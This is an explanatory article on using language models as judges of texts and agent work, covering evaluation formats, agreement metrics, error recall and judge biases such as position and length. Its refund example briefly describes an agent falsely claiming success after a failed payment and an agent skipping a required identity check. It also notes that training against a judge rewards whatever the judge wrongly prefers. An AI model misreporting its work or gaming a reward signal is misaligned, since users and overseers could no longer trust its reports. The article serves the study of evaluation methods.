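# LLM-as-a-Judge: how well language models judge finished texts, and why they struggle to judge the work behind them

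## What is an LLM judge, and what can it be asked to judge?

LLM-as-a-judge is an evaluation method in which a large language model (LLM) gives a verdict on another system's output. The verdict can be a score, a preference between two texts, a label such as "pass", or a written critique. Researchers first used such judges mainly on finished texts, such as summaries and chatbot replies. Many now also use them on the work of agents, which are language models that carry out a task in steps, calling tools such as a database query or a payment system and reading the results. Researchers disagree about whether a method that spread because it worked on texts can also assess this kind of work. The answer depends a good deal on what material the judge receives and what question it must answer.

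### Why evaluators turned to language models

A customer tells an online shop that an $80 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. An agent handles the request and replies, "I'm sorry about the kettle. I've refunded the $80 to your card." A person can grade that reply in seconds, but grading becomes harder when there are many replies or the work takes longer to read. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's 2025 test of AI models on professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had experts compare unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model went through nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total. The team also trained an automated grader that is faster and cheaper than the experts, but they do not consider it a full substitute.

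Older automatic scores cost almost nothing to run. BLEU, best known from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, count the words and short word sequences that a text shares with a reference text. This works badly when many different wordings would be acceptable. "Sorry about that, the money's on its way back to you" shares few words with the agent's reply but serves much the same purpose. "I haven't refunded the $80 to your card" shares nearly all the words of the reply's second sentence but means the opposite.

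Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) measured this weakness in *G-Eval*. They compared automatic scores with human ratings of news summaries, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. One version of ROUGE averaged 0.165. G-Eval, which prompted GPT-4 with a description of the task and the criteria, averaged 0.514. The best earlier method, a medium-sized neural network called UniEval, was much closer at 0.474, but G-Eval needed no reference text, and an evaluator could change the criteria by rewriting a paragraph of English.

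The name came a few months later, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which systematically compared LLM judgments with two sources of human opinion. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and coding. Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. GPT-4's preferences matched the human ones more than 80% of the time when ties were left out, and LLM judges soon became standard.

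LLM judges are used most visibly to compare models. Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, publishes a widely quoted index, and at least four of the nine tests behind the current version rely on LLM judges (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). In one, a model checks whether an answer is equivalent to a reference answer. In another, judges compare two sets of business documents, and the company converts the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses against different opponents into one number per player. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) describes this combination of paired comparison and Elo as central to the evaluation of generative models.

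Judges also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Open Rubric System* (2026), for example, derives the reward by comparing two answers criterion by criterion. A judge's mistakes matter more here than on a leaderboard because training can reinforce them. Liu and colleagues warned in 2023 that models might overfit to the judge's criteria and drift from the real ones. A similar concern applies to a third use, labelling and filtering training data. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that unverified labels can amplify the judge's existing biases.

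Gu and colleagues distinguish between judging an agent's whole process and judging one stage of it, where the verdict can determine what the agent does next. Companies also use LLM judges to grade the agents in their products. According to Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the video-editing company Descript moved from grading its agent by hand to using LLM judges, with criteria from its product team and periodic checks against human graders.

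### One judging call, from prompt to verdict

Suppose the shop wants a score for the kettle reply. A program inserts the customer's message and the agent's answer into a template. In their template for single answers, Zheng and colleagues instruct the model to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must explain itself briefly before giving a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets.

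The program sends all this to the model as one text. The model generates its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the explanation comes before the rating and can influence it. The model might write that the reply includes an apology and the amount but no payment date, and then give it an 8. The program searches the response for the brackets and stores the 8 inside them.

That last step can fail because a judge may write "Response 1 is better" on one occasion and "The better one is response 1" on the next, and a search rule made for one wording misses the other. In one of their experiments, Zheng and colleagues found that up to 3.8% of verdicts were wrongly formatted for two of the three models they tried, and none for GPT-4. Developers can prescribe the form of the last sentence, or they can use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a fixed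 format. Gu and colleagues caution that constrained decoding can distort the model's output and lower its quality. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, repeats a call if the output does not conform, and reports an evaluation failure if the output still cannot be parsed. Silently dropping such cases would leave a score based only on the cases where the verdict could be parsed.

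A program can also read the score from the model's probabilities instead of its words. Liu and colleagues did this because judges mostly gave whole numbers and often favoured one of them, such as 3 on a scale of 5, which left many texts tied. Their formula weights each possible score s by the probability p(s) that the model assigns to it:

score = Σ p(s) × s

If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the weighted average is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1, whereas the single score it outputs would most likely be 4. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 responses.

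### Scores, pairs, rubrics and references

The shop could have asked its question differently. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) sorts judging calls by whether the judge receives one candidate, two, or a longer list. The judge can then score each candidate, rank them, or select the best.

Scoring answers one at a time takes relatively few calls, because the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of answers. But a judge may give two slightly different answers the same score, and Zheng and colleagues expect absolute scores to shift more than preferences do when the judge model changes. Comparing two answers makes small differences easier to detect, and Gu and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges agree better with people in this format. However, comparing every pair of n systems takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per question, which is 15 for six systems and 1,225 for fifty. Most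 evaluators also run each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. Zheng and colleagues declare a winner only if the same answer wins both times.

A rubric replaces the overall impression with written criteria. For a support agent handling a refund, Anthropic's guide gives three: the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration, explained the resolution clearly, and based its response on what it found when it looked up the refund policy. A judge can answer yes or no to each. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the advantages of rubrics: each case can have its own criteria, and the judge doesn't have to compare two outputs or calibrate a numerical scale. Anthropic recommends a separate judging call for each dimension and an option to answer "Unknown" when the judge lacks information. That option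 matters for the third criterion, because a judge can't tell from the kettle reply alone whether the agent looked up the policy.

The evaluator can also supply a reference answer. This helps most when a confident mistake might mislead the judge. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions, with the answers shown in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. GPT-4 had written each reference solution itself, in a separate step before it saw the answers it had to grade.

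Evaluators often combine the formats. In *BenGER*, the judge receives the legal task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution, and awards points on several rubric dimensions. A program then converts the total out of 100 to the German grading scale of 0 to 18.

### What the judge has to go on

All these calls fit one definition. In their survey of the field, You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write it as

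verdict = J(x, C)

where J is the judge, x is the thing under judgement and C is the context that the evaluator supplies with it: the instructions, the customer's message, a rubric, perhaps a reference answer or worked examples. An LLM judge of this type is a fixed-context judge. It has x, C and whatever it learned in training, and it cannot look anything up or run anything. (Gu and colleagues use nearly the same formula but treat J as a probability distribution over outputs, a reminder that identical inputs can produce different verdicts.)

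The formula implies limits on what a judge can detect. Two refund runs can end in the same reply even if the $80 was paid in only one of them. If C holds only the customer's message and a rubric, x and C are identical for both runs, so no improvement in the judge's reasoning could tell them apart. According to You and colleagues, the missing evidence can be the state of an outside system, such as the payment records, or a fact the judge doesn't know, such as a change the shop made to its policy last week.

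In one of its prompts, Artificial Analysis instructs its judges for rubric checks to use only evidence from the submitted documents, and not to fail a criterion merely because they cannot open a cited source. The judges assess whether the citation is present, specific and well formed. This instruction is fair for a judge without access to the sources, but a well-formed citation could pass even if the cited report contradicts the claim. Tool-using judges, known in the literature as Agent-as-a-Judge, can open files, run code or query a system before they decide.

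### Four things to judge in one refund

An evaluator has to choose what to put in the place of x, and with an agent there are at least four candidates.

The final answer is the text the customer reads at the end. The end state is the condition of the shop's systems after the agent stops, including whether the payment records contain an $80 refund and whether the ticket is closed. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may finish by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The trajectory is the ordered record of every message, tool call and result along the way, including the identity check, the order lookup, the policy lookup and the call to the payment system. Intermediate artefacts are things the agent made during the work, such as a note on which clause of the policy applies or a calculation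 of the amount due. They matter little in a refund, but in a software project they include the plan, the tests and half-finished versions of the program.

A fault in one of these may not show in the others. Suppose the payment system returned an error and the agent sent its cheerful reply anyway. The final answer is faultless but the end state is wrong, which is called false success. Salesforce, the business-software company, explains such cases by treating an agent's words and its actions as separate outputs. Or suppose the agent paid the right amount but skipped the identity check. The answer and the end state are correct, but the trajectory is not. This is a corrupt success, a run that reaches the right end state but breaks the required procedure. Or suppose the agent's note gives the refund period as 90 days when the policy allows 30. The kettle is ten days old, so the mistake changes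 nothing this time, and only someone who reads the note will find it.

Ordinary code is better suited to some of these checks than an LLM judge. In Anthropic's refund example, the judge assesses the conversation's tone and clarity and whether the response is based on the policy. Code checks that the ticket was resolved and the refund processed within ten turns. It also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded at most $100 and sent a confirmation. Artificial Analysis uses no LLM judge in its test of agents that work across simulated business applications. Programs inspect the final state to check that the agent achieved its objectives without breaking any guardrails, and a single broken guardrail reduces the task's score to zero.

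How much the trajectory should count is less settled. The same guide that requires the identity check also advises against testing for an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. These positions are compatible if the evaluator separates steps the task requires from steps that only seemed sensible to the test's author. For example, a shop has a reason to require the identity check, but not to require that the agent read the policy before reading the order.

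### Measuring the judge

Evaluators test a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference verdicts, which usually come from people and sometimes from a program that inspected the end state. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases where the two verdicts match. Papers often call it accuracy, as *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does.

An agreement rate means little without knowing how much agreement chance alone would produce. In paired comparisons with three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie), two judges who pick at random agree a third of the time; without ties they agree half the time. Zheng and colleagues print these baselines beside their results for that reason. The problem gets worse when one verdict is much more common than the other, which is the normal situation with a competent agent. Here are invented counts for 200 refund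 runs, 20 of them faulty:

| | Judge flags a fault | Judge passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Faultless runs | 5 | 175 | 180 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The judge is right about 5 + 175 = 180 runs, an agreement rate of 90%. But its recall, the share of real faults that it flags, is only 5/20, or 25%. A judge that passed every run without reading it would also have a 90% agreement rate.

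The false-alarm rate is the share of faultless runs that the judge flags, here 5/180, or about 3%. Recall should be reported alongside the false-alarm rate, because a judge that flags every run has a recall of 100%.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.90, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge flagged runs at its usual rate but at random. The judge flags 5% of runs and 10% are faulty, so by chance it would flag a faulty run in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 of cases and pass a good one in 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, which gives p_e = 0.86. Kappa is then 0.04/0.14, or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the judge that passes everything.

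If the judge returns a score instead of a yes or no, the evaluator must also pick a cut-off and flag the runs that score below it. A stricter cut-off might catch 15 of the 20 faulty runs but raise 45 false alarms. Recall triples to 75%, the false-alarm rate rises to 25%, and agreement drops from 90% to 75%. The better setting depends on what a missed fault costs the shop compared with a needless review, but the agreement rate counts both errors equally.

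AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance across all cut-offs, so there is no need to choose one. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty run is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faultless one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For the yes-or-no verdicts in the table, it is 0.61.

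## How often are its verdicts on finished texts right?

Much of the early confidence in LLM judges came from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences about as often as people agreed with each other. Researchers have since tested whether judges can tell which of two answers is correct and how many of the errors in a text they find. Those results are far more mixed and depend heavily on the judge model and on what it has to work out for itself.

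### Agreement with people

Zheng and colleagues collected answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with no chat training. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, each compared answers to at least 20 questions, casting about 3,000 votes in total. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and any verdict that changed with their order counted as a tie.

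Measured agreement is much lower when ties are counted. On the first turn of the conversations, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time excluding ties, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The 85% comes from the 859 of 1,343 comparisons in which both GPT-4 and the person had a favourite, which were presumably the easier ones.

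A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose three in four people prefer answer A. Two people picked at random then agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, but a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 75% of the time. So GPT-4's lead over the human raters means only that it picked the majority's answer more reliably than a typical rater did. By the same arithmetic, if two people agree 81% of the time, no judge can agree with a random person in more than about 89% of cases, and GPT-4 was already close to that limit in 2023.

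Agreement also depends on how different the compared models are. It rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A developer checking whether a chatbot is slightly better than last week's version would probably get agreement at the lower end of that range.

Later work mostly confirms the result for matters of taste. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews the agreement studies and concludes that, in subjective domains, well-prompted judges agree with humans at least as well as humans agree with each other. The evidence on expert grading is less settled. In *BenGER*, the test of German legal reasoning, the researchers left out one of five human graders at a time and checked whether the LLM judge's marks were at least as close to the remaining graders' marks as the omitted grader's were. GPT-5.4-mini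 and Claude Opus 4.7 each passed against three of the five, though on only 13 to 21 solutions per grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that an LLM's grades on a Polish qualifying exam for public-procurement adjudicators diverged substantially from the expert committee's.

### When people prefer the wrong answer

Agreement studies treat the human verdict as the standard. This is reasonable for tone or helpfulness, but a rater with a few minutes per question often can't check a proof or a program. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue that a judge should consider first whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", the wrong answer "Barcelona" is better than "1+1=2", which is true but irrelevant. They warn that human raters may reverse this order on hard questions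 and favour the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. An agreement study would then count a model's verdict as correct when the model makes the same mistake.

They therefore built a test in which the label doesn't depend on anyone's preference. They took difficult questions with known answers from existing tests, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and checked every attempt with a program. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one. Because one model wrote both answers, their styles are similar and give little hint about which is correct. Another check removed attempts that had failed only because of their formatting. This left 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

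The judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that chose consistently, but for reasons unrelated to correctness, would score 50%.

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that had it write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%. Several models trained specifically for judging scored below 50%. Scores improved quickly with reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored 80.9% at its highest setting.

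The best scores of 2026 are much higher. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured 93.1% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, 90.9% for GPT-5.4 and 88.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. They counted the verdict from only one ordering of each pair, which is more lenient than the original rule. But GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict on only 0.9% of pairs when the order was reversed, so it would have scored at least 92% under the strict rule. Small models still score lower. In the list by You and colleagues, three reasoning judges with about 7 billion parameters score 65% to 68%. They also found no uniform gain from giving judges tools.

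The 93% may overstate judges' general accuracy, because the wrong answers in JudgeBench are GPT-4o's, from 2024, and a model has most trouble judging pairs built from its own unreliable answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs but only 44.8% on a second set that Tan and colleagues built from its own answers. GPT-6 scored 94.7% on 170 pairs from that second set, but those answers are also from 2024. It may do worse on questions that it answers correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

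### How many errors does a judge catch?

In JudgeBench, one of the two answers is always better, but a single text may contain no error at all. Early results on finding errors in single texts were poor. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, had experts label 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 on three tasks: writing maths problems to a specification, checking a claim against evidence, and recognising questions that rest on a false premise. About 62% of GPT-4's responses contained an error.

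GPT-4's ability to find errors in responses written by GPT-4 varied by task. Two versions of the model found 48% and 60% of the faulty maths problems, but only 7% and 12% of the faulty claim checks and 12% and 13% of the errors on the false-premise questions. Human experts found 82% to 95% of the errors in a sample from the same tasks. When GPT-4 did flag an error, it was right at least 80% of the time on every task. Neither taking a majority vote among several models nor sampling the same model five times helped.

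Most responses in that experiment were faulty, so the low recall was obvious. Usually most responses are sound, and low recall on the faulty ones is easy to overlook. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote comments on the programs, and the same models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts spent around 200 hours labelling the comments from six of the models and found only about 7.5% invalid. The invalid comments made wrong suggestions or referred to code that the student had not written.

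Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. About a quarter of the invalid comments got past every judge. The judges made these mistakes even though the prompt contained the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version and the test results.

The agreement rate conceals the problem almost completely. The table below applies the measured rates to 1,000 comments, of which 75 are invalid.

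| Judge | Invalid comments caught (of 75) | Valid comments flagged (of 925) | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 92.5% |
| Recall 25%, false-alarm rate 4% | 19 | 37 | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (recall 53.5%, false-alarm rate 16.2%) | 40 | 150 | 81.5% |

Ranking these judges by agreement exactly reverses their ranking by errors caught. A judge that does no work comes first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest recall of the 14, comes last because its extra false alarms outnumber the extra errors it catches.

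Low recall also makes worse systems look nearly as good as better ones. Suppose one model writes valid comments 92.5% of the time and another only 80%. The judge in the second row would pass 94.4% of the first model's comments (0.96 × 92.5% + 0.75 × 7.5%) and 91.8% of the second model's. The models differ by 12.5 points, but their pass rates differ by only 2.6, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

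Newer judges do better when the error contradicts text they have been given. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), models answered questions from supplied documents, and GPT, Grok and Gemini judges caught between 78% and 91% of the answers that had adopted a planted false claim. Recall fell to 67% for answers that presented both the false claim and the true one. Li and colleagues report that GPT-6 caught 79.6% of the made-up answers and accepted 97.1% of the correct ones on HaluEval, a test in which the judge must decide whether supplied evidence supports a short answer.

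Recall is much lower for errors that take background understanding to spot. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether judges can mark the passages in a text that get a culture wrong. Gemini 3 Flash had the best recall, at 0.48, and judges did worst on errors that called for deeper cultural reasoning. This figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because marking the right passage is harder than saying that a text contains an error. Recall can be even lower in ordinary use. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a recall of well under a quarter for one company's judge, running on live agent conversations.

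Leniency is common but not universal. *UDHRBench* (2026) had four models judge whether responses respected human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar, a model developed for Arabic, missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar's safety filter also often refused to judge responses that violated rights, so an evaluator who drops refused cases would lose the most important ones.

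### Judging what the model cannot solve

Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions and also judge pairs of answers to them, one right and one wrong. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3%. Seeing the right answer next to a wrong one barely helped these two models, although choosing between two answers should be easier than finding one.

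This is probably because a judge has to work out the solution, or at least check each step, before it can tell which answer is right. If it can't, it can only go by how the answers read, and a wrong answer can read well. Results differ by subject, however. GPT-4o judged 75% of the maths pairs correctly but solved only 59% of the problems, perhaps because a faulty step in a derivation is visible in the text. In coding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. A bug may show only when someone traces what the program does with a particular input.

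A more expensive model isn't always a more reliable judge. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a leading model praised a bug in a program. When asked to write the program itself, the model succeeded in one of three attempts, and its own versions contained variants of the same misconception. A smaller model solved the task every time and was not fooled by the bug. The paper recommends having a judge attempt a sample of the tasks before trusting it to grade them. This check cost a few pence per model.

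In larger tests, the choice of model matters most when the judge has to derive the verdict. The table gives Li and colleagues' accuracy figures for GPT-6 Astra and for Qwen3 32B, an open model they ran locally with its reasoning mode off.

| What the judge decides | Test | Qwen3 32B | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the final answer match a reference? | 150 multiple-choice replies | 94.0% | 96.7% |
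| Does the supplied evidence support the answer? | HaluEval, 3,000 answers | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| Which reply is better? | RewardBench, 1,500 pairs | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Which answer to a hard question is correct? | JudgeBench, 350 pairs | 66.9% | 93.1% |

The two models are within five points of each other on the first three tasks and 26 points apart on the last.

Longer reasoning helps with the last task, but only when the judge can find the error by reasoning, as with a contradiction in a logic puzzle. It can't supply a fact the model never learned. When Tan and colleagues raised o3-mini from its low to its high reasoning setting, its score rose from 69% to 90% on reasoning pairs and from 83% to 100% on coding, but only from 63% to 68% on general knowledge.

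A reference answer can give the judge the fact it needs and saves it from having to work out the answer. In the maths experiment where reference solutions cut GPT-4's failures from 14 in 20 to 3, Zheng and colleagues also tried a single prompt that told GPT-4 to solve the problem and then grade, which left 6 failures. GPT-4 could see the candidates' answers while it solved the problem, and it often repeated their mistakes. It could not do this when it wrote the reference solutions beforehand.

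A self-written reference fails if the judge can't solve the problem. In the commit-first experiment, having the judge write its own answer first backfired on a task that neither model could do. Expert references avoid this, but they can make a judge too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM's grades with human ones on legal questions that came with official answers. They agreed in 88.3% of cases. The judge caught about 97% of wrong answers and accepted one in only 0.9% of all cases, but in 10.8% it rejected an answer that people considered correct. Some of these rejected answers were consistent with the official one but less specific.

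Without references or evidence, judges can do little better than chance when assessing factual claims in longer prose. Li and colleagues gave three judges 200 general responses, half of which people had labelled as containing made-up content. GPT-5.4 did best, but it agreed with only 56% of the labels, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and its stated confidence averaged 0.96.

### Where judges do well

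LLM judges are reliable when the prompt contains everything they need for the verdict and they only have to read it carefully. Grading short factual answers against a known answer is nearly a solved problem. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 98% to 100% agreement with a human annotator across three types of question. Judges can also spot bugs that are visible in the code. On RewardBench's code-repair pairs, GPT-6 and JEV both scored 99% to 100%, though JEV costs less than a hundredth as much and returns only probabilities. GPT-6 was right 94.5% of the time about whether a model should have refused a harmful request.

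Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels in the tests. In a sample of 240 HaluEval answers, a member of Li and colleagues' team rechecked those where GPT-6 or JEV disagreed with the official label. Both judges disagreed with the label on 26 answers, and the evidence did not support the label on 24 of them. Correcting the labels raised GPT-6's accuracy on the sample from 87% to 98%. The corrected figure may be slightly too high, because the recheck mostly skipped answers where both judges agreed with the label, and some of those labels could also be wrong.

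## Which features of a text sway the judge without making the text better?

Some of a judge's errors depend on something other than quality, such as which answer comes first or which one has bullet points. Random errors mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but these don't, so a model that uses bullet points will rise in every ranking that relies on a judge that prefers them. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that running more comparisons doesn't help. Training a system against a judge also rewards whatever the judge wrongly prefers.

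### How researchers isolate a bias

The usual method is to change one feature of the material, leave its quality alone, and count how often the verdict changes. Ye, Wang and colleagues automated this for 12 suspected biases in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), using a framework called CALM. In a typical test, the judge compares two answers, a language model rewrites one (for example, by making it longer without improving it), and the judge compares them again. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same. Judges change some verdicts even when the prompt is identical, so the team measured that as a baseline.

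The table gives the lowest and highest results among six judges from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

| Change | Verdicts that stayed the same | Baseline with no change |
|---|---|---|
| The two answers swap places | 57–83% | 86–93% |
| An answer becomes longer | 88–98% | 97–100% |
| An answer takes on an emotional tone | 65–80% | 97–100% |
| An answer gains a fake citation | 66–87% | 86–93% |
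| The prompt claims that most people prefer one answer | 61–79% | 86–93% |

The rows aren't fully comparable. The length and tone tests used factual questions where one answer was clearly better. The other tests used pairs that were closer in quality, where a small bias is more likely to change the verdict.

### Position

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers. They showed each pair to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. GPT-4 chose whichever came first in 30% of cases and whichever came second in 5%. Claude-v1 chose the first answer in 75% of cases, but when the team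 renamed the assistants in the prompt, this fell to 11% and it more often chose the second. This suggests that Claude-v1 was partly favouring the name "Assistant A".

This test is deliberately hard, since even people might not be able to tell such answers apart. Current judges do better on more varied pairs. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) reversed the order of the answers for 17 judges, which changed the verdict on an average of 10% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about 2% of their JudgeBench verdicts, while GPT-4o-mini changed 38%. The models ran with their built-in reasoning off or nearly off, so some may do better in normal use.

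A judge can be sensitive to order without favouring one position overall. MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B both changed nearly a fifth of their MT-Bench verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. MiniMax's changes almost balanced out, and its win rate for the first position was only 2 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for Qwen.

The favoured position can also vary with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order of the summaries it compared affected its verdict on 329 pairs, and on 273 of those it chose whichever summary came second. An evaluator therefore can't measure the bias once and apply the same correction to every task.

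Nobody has established what causes position bias. Zheng and colleagues suspect either the training data or the way these models process text from left to right. The bias gets worse when there are more answers to compare. When Ye and colleagues gave judges three or four answers to choose from, most judges kept fewer than half of their verdicts when the order changed.

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and call a tie if the verdicts disagree, which doubles the number of judgments. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measures the remedy's effect with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, on 400 pairs of MT-Bench answers that had human verdicts.

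| | First answer wins | Second answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 214 | 174 | 12 |
| Two calls, disagreement counts as a tie | 180 | 166 | 54 |
| Human verdicts | 158 | 145 | 97 |

With one call, the first answer won 55% of the comparisons that had a winner (214 of 388). With two calls, and the order of the answers swapped between them, it won 52% (180 of 346), the same share as in the human verdicts. Swapping removed the lean towards the first answer by turning 34 of its wins and 8 of the second answer's wins into ties.

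Only some of these new ties were improvements. Measured against the human verdicts, 19 of the judge's verdicts went from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong. At the low randomness setting used here, the first of the two calls should nearly always repeat the original verdict. If it did, the 19 are pairs that people also considered tied, and the 16 are pairs where the judge picked the right winner at first but failed to confirm it in the second call. The other seven were wrong before and after. Overall agreement rose only from 66.0% to 66.7%.

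Swapping looks much worse on LLMBar, a test in which one answer is always better and the other is superficially appealing. On 200 of its pairs, swapping cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 83.5% to 76.0% and GPT-4o's from 73% to 62%. But this scoring could hardly have shown a gain, because it counts a tie as an error. Swapping therefore lowers accuracy when it turns a right winner into a tie, and doesn't raise it when it turns a wrong winner into a tie. In practice, a tie is often less harmful than a wrong winner.

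Showing each pair once, in a random order, needs only one call and balances out the order bias over a large sample, but individual verdicts remain unreliable. *DIAL* (2026) estimates the order effect statistically and separates it from the quality of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues put three example judgments in the prompt, GPT-4's consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%, but each call became four times as expensive, and they warn that a more consistent judge may not be more accurate. *FiRE* (2026), a test of translation judges, finds that sensitivity to order doesn't fully explain why judges disagree with people on hard cases.

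### Length

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Zheng and colleagues tested it with 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 reworded each list without adding information, and the team inserted the reworded list before the original, so a five-item list became ten items that made every point twice. As judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

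Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether judges still prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. Soumik tested five of the same judges and found a strong preference for longer answers in three of them.

The choice of test probably explains the difference. Norman and colleagues used existing MT-Bench answers, where length and quality vary together, so a correlation can't separate a judge's reaction to length from its reaction to quality. They caution against concluding that the bias is gone. Soumik used 50 purpose-made pairs, each with a short answer (64 words on average) and an expanded version (178 words on average) that was mostly filler. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter one.

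The results differed by model family. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers at −0.12. Soumik also tested whether the judges could recognise useful length, using 25 pairs of one complete answer and one cut off after about 40% of the text. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So Claude and GPT-4o rewarded completeness but not padding, while the Gemini and Llama models rewarded both. The evidence for differences between families is limited, because only Google had more than one model in the test and Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs.

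Other studies also find that the preference for longer answers varies from model to model. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three judge models but none in a fourth, Skywork. A model can even prefer short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which are trained to score answers during reinforcement learning, on school maths problems. One based on Llama picked the correct answer 81% of the time when that answer was concise and 56% when it was wordy. DeBERTa, an older type of model, picked it 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was wordy.

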